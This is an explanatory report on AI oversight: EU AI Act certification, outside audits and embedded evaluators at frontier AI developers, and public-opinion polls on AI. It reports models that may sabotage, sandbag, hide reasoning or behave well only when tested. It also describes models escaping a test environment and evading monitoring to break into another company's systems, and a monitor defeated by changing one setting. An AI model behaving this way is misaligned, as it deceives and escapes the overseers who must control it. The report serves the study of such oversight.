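A testing company that wants to become a notified body applies to the *notifying authority* in its own country. It has to prove its competence and independence, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body. If the authority is satisfied, it informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the applicant has no accreditation certificate. The Commission settles any objection.

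Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI, so a body designated for medical scanners would also have to be designated for face recognition before certifying it. The Omnibus introduced codes for these kinds of AI: eleven for AI under different product laws, three for biometrics and eight for types of technology, one of which includes AI agents.

According to Osborne Clarke's text, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market such systems, or do consultancy work that might compromise their judgement. The body also needs liability insurance and enough in-house technical staff to evaluate its subcontractors' work.

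The provider still chooses and pays the notified body. The Act makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one, since a provider may not apply to two bodies at once and the bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. But a provider that already knows which body is lenient can apply to it first.

A certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. There must be a way to appeal the body's decisions.

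A notifying authority can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, and the Commission can do so if the member state fails to act. The authority must then have any improperly issued certificates suspended or withdrawn. Other certificates can remain valid for nine months if an authority confirms that the AI systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Supervision does not guarantee that these bodies will catch problems. The EU's system of notified bodies failed to stop a French company from selling breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

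### Too few bodies and late standards

Probably no notified bodies have been designated under the AI Act yet. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said after the political agreement on the Omnibus that designation could begin only once the EU and its member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. It warned that this would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier process, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. But the Omnibus also gives the late creation of national authorities as a reason for delay, and notified bodies can't be designated without those authorities.

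As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess the AI in those products if an authority has checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules begin in August 2028. Manufacturers that want an assessment close to that deadline may therefore still depend on new designations.

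Harmonised standards are late as well. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them. Once it has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For a provider, this replaces a vague duty such as "appropriate" accuracy with a list of things to do. If the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Commission can write *common specifications* with the same effect. In July 2026 the EU's legislators still considered both the standards and the specifications so delayed that keeping the original date would significantly raise companies' costs.

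The delays in standards and notified bodies make each other worse. A company selling face recognition needs a notified body because there are no standards for it to apply. If both were still missing in December 2027, it could not lawfully put a new system on the market, apart from exceptions for emergencies and for customers such as the police. Companies could still sell new hiring tools, because they can use internal control with or without standards, but they would have less guidance and authorities would have less to hold them to.

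Until the standards are available, an assessor can use one of the catalogues of checks that researchers have written. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues in the Light of the AI Act* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) applies the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to a publicly available AI system. The catalogue gave the evaluation a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. The system no longer had an active development team, which limited what the researchers could establish, and they stressed how much certification depends on complete documentation. This work in progress covers only one system, but outside assessors generally face a similar difficulty because they rely heavily on records that the provider wrote.

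### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard under which Schellman certified Anthropic. The standard requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. An auditor then checks whether the required processes exist and whether staff follow them.

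The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or list dangerous abilities a model must not have. An organisation could carefully assess a model's risks, record them, have the right manager accept them, and still release a model that most outsiders would consider unsafe. A good process makes this less likely, though, and a company with no process would be more worrying.

A notified body working under the AI Act examines a management system, as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does, but it must also examine the documentation of each AI system, so its certificate is in principle more informative. The maker of a hiring tool can't use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of the Act's own procedure, because only standards cited in the Official Journal create a presumption of conformity.

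ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on the general standard for management system certifiers and adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know and how long an audit should take. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether a firm is fit to certify others. This could exclude firms that sell quick certificates without understanding AI, but it doesn't change who chooses and pays the certifier.

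### What outsiders can see

The Act produces a lot of evidence, but most of it goes to authorities and notified bodies, which must keep it confidential.

| Step | What the public can see | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The database entry, including any exemption the provider used | The reasoning behind an exemption |
| Testing and documentation | Instructions for use, with accuracy figures and known risks | Training data, test reports and design choices |
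| Internal control | The provider's declaration | The assessment behind it |
| Notified-body assessment | The certificate, its expiry date and the body's name or number | The full assessment and any refusals |
| CE mark | The mark, with a number if a notified body took part | Nothing further |
| Monitoring | Whether the system is on sale, withdrawn or recalled | Logs, performance data and incident reports |
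| Reassessment | A new declaration or certificate | Why a provider thought a change too small to need one |

The public sees even less when the police or migration authorities use a system. Providers register these systems in a non-public part of the database, even though the people the systems affect often have the most to lose.

Refusals are the most serious omission from the public record for anyone trying to judge a notified body. The body has to report them to its notifying authority and to other notified bodies, but not to the public. An outsider can therefore count the certificates a body has issued but not the applications it has turned down. Even a refusal rate wouldn't prove how strict a body was, since it might attract unusually good or bad applicants.

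### The argument over self-assessment

The Act's preamble defends starting with internal control, in which providers assess their own systems, on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety and the risks in Annex III are different in kind. A laboratory that can test whether a pacemaker fails may not know how to test whether a hiring tool is fair. The provider's engineers know the system best, and an incompetent outside check could give the public false confidence.

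Self-assessment is also cheaper and faster. With outside assessment, a company that updates its hiring tool every month might have to submit a dozen changes a year to a notified body, which small companies would find hardest to afford. If the EU required outside assessment of every Annex III system while no notified bodies were available, it would in effect ban new Annex III systems.

In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft Act, the EU's data protection authorities called for third-party assessment before sale to be the general rule for high-risk AI. Auditing theory offers good support for their position, because a provider that fails its own product loses all the revenue from it, while an outside auditor that fails it risks one client's fee. A provider that assesses itself also chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, so an honest mistake can go unnoticed at every step.

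How well self-assessment works therefore depends on enforcement after the sale. The maximum fine for breaking the main rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small company with a turnover of €20 million that could save €300,000 by not fixing a biased hiring tool would therefore face a fine of at most €600,000. On fines alone, it would have no financial reason to fix the tool unless it expected at least a 50% chance of being caught. The authorities can also order it to withdraw the tool, which may be a stronger deterrent. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, which weakens the deterrent for them as well.

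Problems with hiring tools could be hard to detect because rejected applicants rarely know how the tool scored them and can't compare their scores with other people's. An authority could learn a good deal at modest cost by submitting CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex or apparent ethnicity, and it can legally demand the provider's documentation. If authorities run such tests often, self-assessment could work reasonably well for hiring tools, and outside certifiers would add little beyond expense. But if authorities mostly wait for complaints, the CE mark on a hiring tool will be about as reliable as the company's own claim that the tool complies.

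## How outside audits of frontier AI developers work

The AI Act's conformity assessment doesn't apply to general-purpose models such as Claude, so no notified body certifies them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, mostly negotiate with outside evaluators over what the evaluators can see and publish. Readers need to know those terms, as well as the evaluator's conclusion, to judge how much a favourable verdict is worth.

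### From agreement to publication

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good example of an outside audit because it describes METR's evidence in detail. Anthropic had written a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. The report considered nine ways the harm might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

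The developer and the outside evaluator agree on terms before an examination begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends settling access, security rules, legal protections and the evaluator's independence in advance. The two sides also need to agree on the scope, which people reading the results can easily overlook. For example, Anthropic's report didn't consider whether Opus 4 could help a novice make biological weapons, so METR's agreement with the report doesn't cover that danger.

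Next, the evaluator gathers evidence. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft critique by one of its internal teams, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to rule that Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy. METR also used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

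METR followed up in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and what the company had done about a "deceptive AI persona" that appeared in early versions of the model. It also asked whether training might have made the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, a less reliable guide to its behaviour. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, which was worth asking, but it was relying on their employer for the answer.

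The company usually sees a draft of the auditor's review. One draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems with Anthropic's report. After revisions to both documents, the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant problems, including some new ones. METR found no critical problem, meaning one severe enough to make it reject the report's main conclusion. These exchanges improve a company's report, but the public never sees the weaker version that the company first thought good enough to send out for review.

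The company then decides what to remove from the report. Anthropic showed METR its report with and without the redactions and asked METR to comment publicly on them. METR checked how much Anthropic had cut, whether its reasons were sound, whether they outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into training Opus 4.

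METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. A model might pursue a bad goal "instinctively", without writing down anything a monitor could catch. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, based on the model's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models. Anthropic had also argued that its training would have made it hard for Opus 4 to underperform deliberately. METR replied that the report included too little about that training to support the claim.

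METR could not check many things because its evidence came almost entirely from Anthropic's documents, data samples and staff. Its own measurements of the models came from earlier work. METR could find a bad inference or notice that something was missing, but it would have struggled to tell whether Anthropic had picked a flattering sample.

A good evaluator also follows up. After METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report inadequate, Anthropic prepared changes. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for the expected changes, with an appendix on the differences. It promised a further review if Anthropic's final text differed from those changes in ways that affected its opinion. Because both reviews are public, readers can see that Anthropic needed to improve its case.

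Contracts can undermine outside audits. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part. But if developers withdrew from every unfavourable review, only favourable ones would be published, however strict the evaluators were.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

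Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models over the internet, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. And models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

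During internal testing at OpenAI in July 2026, models escaped a restricted test environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident supports the argument about internal use, because a test of the final version could not have prevented harm that happened earlier in development.

METR has found direct evidence that controls matter. In March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and no test of Claude alone could have found it.

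Apollo Research also wants outsiders to assess the training process. Its main concern is *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Evidence about how a model was trained is too sensitive to publish, but a third party could examine it and report only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building products, and that one evaluator could apply those skills at several companies. Apollo does this kind of work, so it would benefit if developers agreed.

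These arguments have led to the *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside a developer with continuing access to its internal systems and information. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have long worked on site. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site evaluators see more and can handle secrets more safely, because they can use the company's own devices and locked rooms instead of connecting over the internet.

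Working on site doesn't guarantee good access, though. After the Hugging Face break-in, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the AI agents had behaved. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts to fill gaps in what OpenAI had first provided. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

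### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI audits. They define such an audit as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep, secure access to non-public information. A test of a public chatbot is not an audit by this definition, and neither is a review that only checks whether the company's argument is consistent.

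The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, because a model that looks safe can still cause harm if the company protects it badly or ignores warnings. The table shows what each level offers and what a reader must still assume.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | What a reader must take on faith | Feasible now? |
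|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | That the company's information is accurate and complete, and that its wider practices are sound | Yes; the best of current practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | That the company has been honest about whatever the auditor did not verify | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
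| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions and more direct checks | That the company has not carried out a careful deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | That the auditor is competent and honest, and that the findings are still current | Not yet |

METR's sabotage review would be around AAL-1 on this scale, since it relied heavily on Anthropic's own material. The review is still useful, because an honest company can easily make mistakes about a new technology, and an AAL-1 audit can catch many of them. It offers much less protection against a company that wants to mislead.

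Because even AAL-4 depends on an honest auditor, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

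Audits also go out of date, because a developer can within days change a model, its instructions or its tools, and an accurate finding may then become misleading. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. They suggest occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and automated monitoring of the rest, with extra reviews after incidents and major releases. METR's sabotage review already had a simple condition of this kind, because its verdict extended to future models only if they fell within the scope Anthropic had specified.

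Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. An evaluator with a serious concern could take it to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have carried out these promises quite differently.

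Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR's team at Anthropic has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

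OpenAI's programme, which it announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI can ask all four to redact confidential information and delay publication. The table compares the main terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use | Limits on what it publishes |
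|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Access like an employee's | Narrow redactions; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Redactions; restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Redactions and possible delays |
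| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed rules on how to treat conversations with staff. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week,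 but Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

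Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the complete findings.

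The rule against publishing results on internal-only models is the most damaging restriction in Transluce's agreement. Embedded evaluation is supposed to reveal risks that arise before release, but Transluce could not tell the public about a serious problem it found in an unreleased model. The safety committee would know, so the company might still fix the problem.

Delays in publishing findings are easier to defend. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. If an evaluator finds a way to switch off a company's monitoring, publishing it immediately could help an attacker. But there is less reason for secrecy once the company has fixed the problem, so a fixed time limit would be much better than an open-ended right to ask for more time.

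Anthropic's terms are stronger on paper, but how it uses its right to redact will matter as much as the wording. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Under the newer and closer arrangement with Anthropic, METR reported in November that the company had redacted most of METR's best evidence. Better access may lead to more redaction because the evaluator sees more secrets, so its verdict may be better founded but harder for readers to check.

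### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It contained four commitments but no dates. As Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported, the companies agreed deadlines in December with a government task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The deadlines cover four areas:

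| Area | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight | Form a team to monitor model safety | |
| Outside scrutiny | Hire an external auditor | |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Board review | | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Companies could meet the commitment to "hire an external auditor" by giving a team of specialists months of access to unreleased models, or by paying a consultancy to spend two weeks reading policy documents. The commitment doesn't specify what the auditor must examine, which criteria it must use, or how much it must publish.

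The word "hire" also makes it unclear whether Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR would count, because METR takes no funding from AI companies. Anthropic described its September pledge more broadly, as a promise to work with outside "auditors or evaluators". It is also unclear what an auditor would examine at Nvidia, which mainly makes chips.

The accord could still help with a problem that Charnock and colleagues identify. When outside assessment is voluntary, a company that accepts it risks embarrassment and legal trouble that its more secretive competitors avoid. If all six companies keep the promise, none will be at a disadvantage for having an auditor, although one with a strict auditor might still be worse off than one with a lenient auditor.

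### What the law requires

The strongest EU provision is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter commits signatories to having adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when a company has searched early for qualified evaluators but found none. The second exception could matter a lot while so few organisations can do this testing.

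California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, depends on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, though they don't have to use any. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Tests of finished models miss this internal use, but the company writes the summary itself.

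New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California. It requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents, but not to commission an independent audit. Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements.

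These rules would produce different evidence about the same company. A signatory of the EU code should be able to show outside tests of its model. A developer covered by the Illinois law should be able to show an outside opinion on whether it met its legal duties. In California or New York, a developer might have only its own description of how it uses outsiders. Tests of a model and audits of a company's conduct miss different problems, so the EU and Illinois approaches would work better together than either alone.

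### The limits of evaluation

Evaluators still lack some of the methods they need, and no contract or law can supply them. The clearest gap is in testing models that can recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of deception could behave well whenever it noticed an evaluation and differently once in use.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises no tests, an evaluator who runs 500 of them is almost certain to see at least one failure. If it recognises 80% of them, only 100 tests are informative, and the chance of seeing no failure rises to about 13%. If it recognises 95%, only 25 are informative, and the chance is about 60%. An evaluator who saw no failures would report 500 clean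 results in any of these cases, without knowing how many of the tests were informative.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators should design tests assuming that an AI system may understand its situation and reason strategically about it. They recommend using game theory, which would require evaluators to state what a system stands to gain by behaving well in a test. This can expose a weak argument that a system is safe, but it doesn't reveal a particular model's goals.

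Reading a model's chain of thought can help auditors tell whether it suspects a test, because models sometimes write that they do. But METR's worry about "instinctive" misbehaviour applies here too. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, also warns that developers could lose this evidence if competition pushes them towards models that don't reason in readable text. IAPS also argues that outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

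Test results also depend on the tester's effort. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought it plausible that the same model could reliably do hour-long software tasks within a very expensive system, such as one that ran it 1,000 times and chose the most common answer. METR did not think this would make Opus 4 dangerous, partly because of the cost. But when a model fails a test, this shows only that it couldn't do the task with the tools and money the tester used, and someone else may later spend more.

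Even excellent access can leave experts unsure. In its November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing all the evidence would have let other experts try to interpret it but might not have settled the question.

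## Surveys of what the public knows and expects of AI

Surveys about AI measure three things that are easy to confuse. *Awareness* is whether people have heard of AI, *concern* is how much they worry about it, and *knowledge* is what they understand about how it works and which rules apply to it. A nurse might hear about AI every day and fear for her job without knowing whether any law covers the software her hospital uses. People who worry about AI have a reason to want outside checks on it, but they need to know something about the checkers to tell good ones from bad ones.

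### Awareness

Almost everyone in the United States and Britain has heard of AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 48% had heard or read "a lot" about it, 48% "a little" and 3% nothing. In December 2022, 26% had heard a lot and 15% nothing. Pew stopped defining AI at the start of the question in 2026, so the latest figures aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones, but nearly all of the rise came before the change. Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI* reports that 95% of people in Britain had heard of AI in the third wave of a government survey, up from 89% a year earlier.

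Surveys that ask whether people have heard of AI don't show what they picture when a pollster mentions it. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. Only about 1% mentioned work and jobs, and another 1% medicine. The EU's AI Act concentrates on uses in areas like work and medicine, but a respondent who wants strict checks on AI may well be thinking of ChatGPT rather than software that ranks job applicants.

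### Concern in the autumn of 2026

The latest figures come from four American polls. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out on 18 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on interviews with 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, came out on 30 September. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) used interviews from 1 to 5 October.

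| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| AP-NORC | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
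| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm, 13% no opinion |
| Navigator Research | Overall view of AI | 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable |

Almost half of Americans view AI favourably, while 73% worry about human survival. One person can consistently give both answers. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, so someone who put the chance at 2% could reasonably be somewhat concerned and still enjoy using a chatbot.

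Asking people to choose between two worries also gives a different impression from asking about each separately. CBS found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about autonomous AI agents or about humans using AI to do harm, only 33% chose the agents, while 52% chose the humans. Many of the 52% presumably worry about both.

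The answers a poll offers also affect its results. When Pew asked about the pace of AI in February, 63% thought it too fast, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64%. But Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose, and only 19% thought the pace about right and 2% too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports 27% and 8% for those two answers in AP-NORC's poll. The polls were seven months apart, so opinion may have moved, but it looks as though people who think AI is moving too fast hold that view fairly firmly, while many of the others have no settled view.

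An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, a higher share than Pew and AP-NORC found, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov surveys people who volunteered for its panel, while Pew and AP-NORC recruit theirs at random. That could explain some of the difference, as could differences in question wording or timing.

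Of the four results, only Navigator's suggests a rapid change. Net favourability towards AI rose from −9 in September, when 42% of its respondents viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably, to +1 a month later. If Navigator interviewed 1,000 people each time, chance alone could move that figure by about 8 points either way, and weighting the sample would usually widen the margin. A real shift is plausible, but it could be much smaller than 10 points. Navigator also reported a 22-point swing among men aged 55 and over, but a sample of 1,000 would include perhaps 170 of them, with a margin of about 20 points, so the swing is weak evidence that their views changed.

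Answers to Quinnipiac's question on daily life have changed much less recently. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm than good in March, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September the figure was 53%, despite prominent warnings in the intervening months about AI agents escaping human control.

### Which benefits and harms people expect

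Americans' expectations of AI vary widely by area of life. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about its likely effect on 13 areas over the next ten years. The questions were split between a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a good effect (57%) than a bad one (16%). Personal privacy came last, with 6% expecting a good effect and 69% a bad one, and expectations for jobs and children's online safety were little better. 30% weren't sure how AI would affect competition with China.

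In Navigator's poll, 67% liked the idea of AI detecting cyberattacks, but 75% were concerned about criminals and other bad actors using AI to carry them out.

People who use AI tend to be more hopeful about it. Among heavy users in Annenberg's survey, 29% expected AI to be good for the United States and 29% expected it to be bad, compared with 9% and 54% of non-users. This doesn't show that using AI makes people more hopeful, because those who dislike it have good reason to avoid it. Many users are also worried. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of all Americans were worried about AI in August, as were 48% of those who used it daily. The share who were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

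### Differences between countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, includes a survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Across the 30 countries, 59% agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% agreed that AI products made them nervous. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years. Excitement was generally lower and nervousness higher in Europe and North America. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 percentage points in a year.

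The largest international study, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 83% of people expected a wide range of benefits from AI, but only 46% were willing to trust AI systems.

International comparisons like this one need care because the study ran online. Stanford HAI points out, for example, that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The researchers found that differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. That adjustment doesn't fully solve the problem, since a Nigerian graduate who answers online surveys may differ from one who doesn't.

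The British appear more hopeful about AI than Americans. In the fourth wave of the British government's survey, published in December 2024 with more than 5,000 respondents, 43% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 33% a negative one and 20% a neutral one (UKAuthority, *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI*, 2024). When Pew asked Americans about the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, 40% a negative one and 31% an equal mixture. But the British figures are more than a year older than Pew's, and "neutral" doesn't mean the same as "equally positive and negative". Even in Britain, the words people associated with AI were mostly negative (Trendall, *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, 2024).

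### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States. The table uses AI Index figures to show the share of each group expecting AI to have a positive effect over 20 years.

| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
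| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Pew's experts had written papers or given talks for AI conferences, and their work related to AI. They know how the technology works, but not necessarily what it will do to wages or hospitals, and many of them earn a living from it, so the gaps between their answers and the public's shouldn't be read as a measure of public ignorance. The experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (39% against 64%). Even if a cashier and an AI researcher agreed about which jobs AI will replace, they could disagree about whether the result is good.

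### What people know about the rules

Most surveys ask people how much they think they know about AI but don't test them. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that about half of respondents in the Melbourne and KPMG study felt they didn't understand AI or when and how it is used, though three in five said they could use it effectively. A survey could test knowledge by asking Europeans whether a company needs an outside inspection before selling software that ranks job applicants, to which the correct answer is no.

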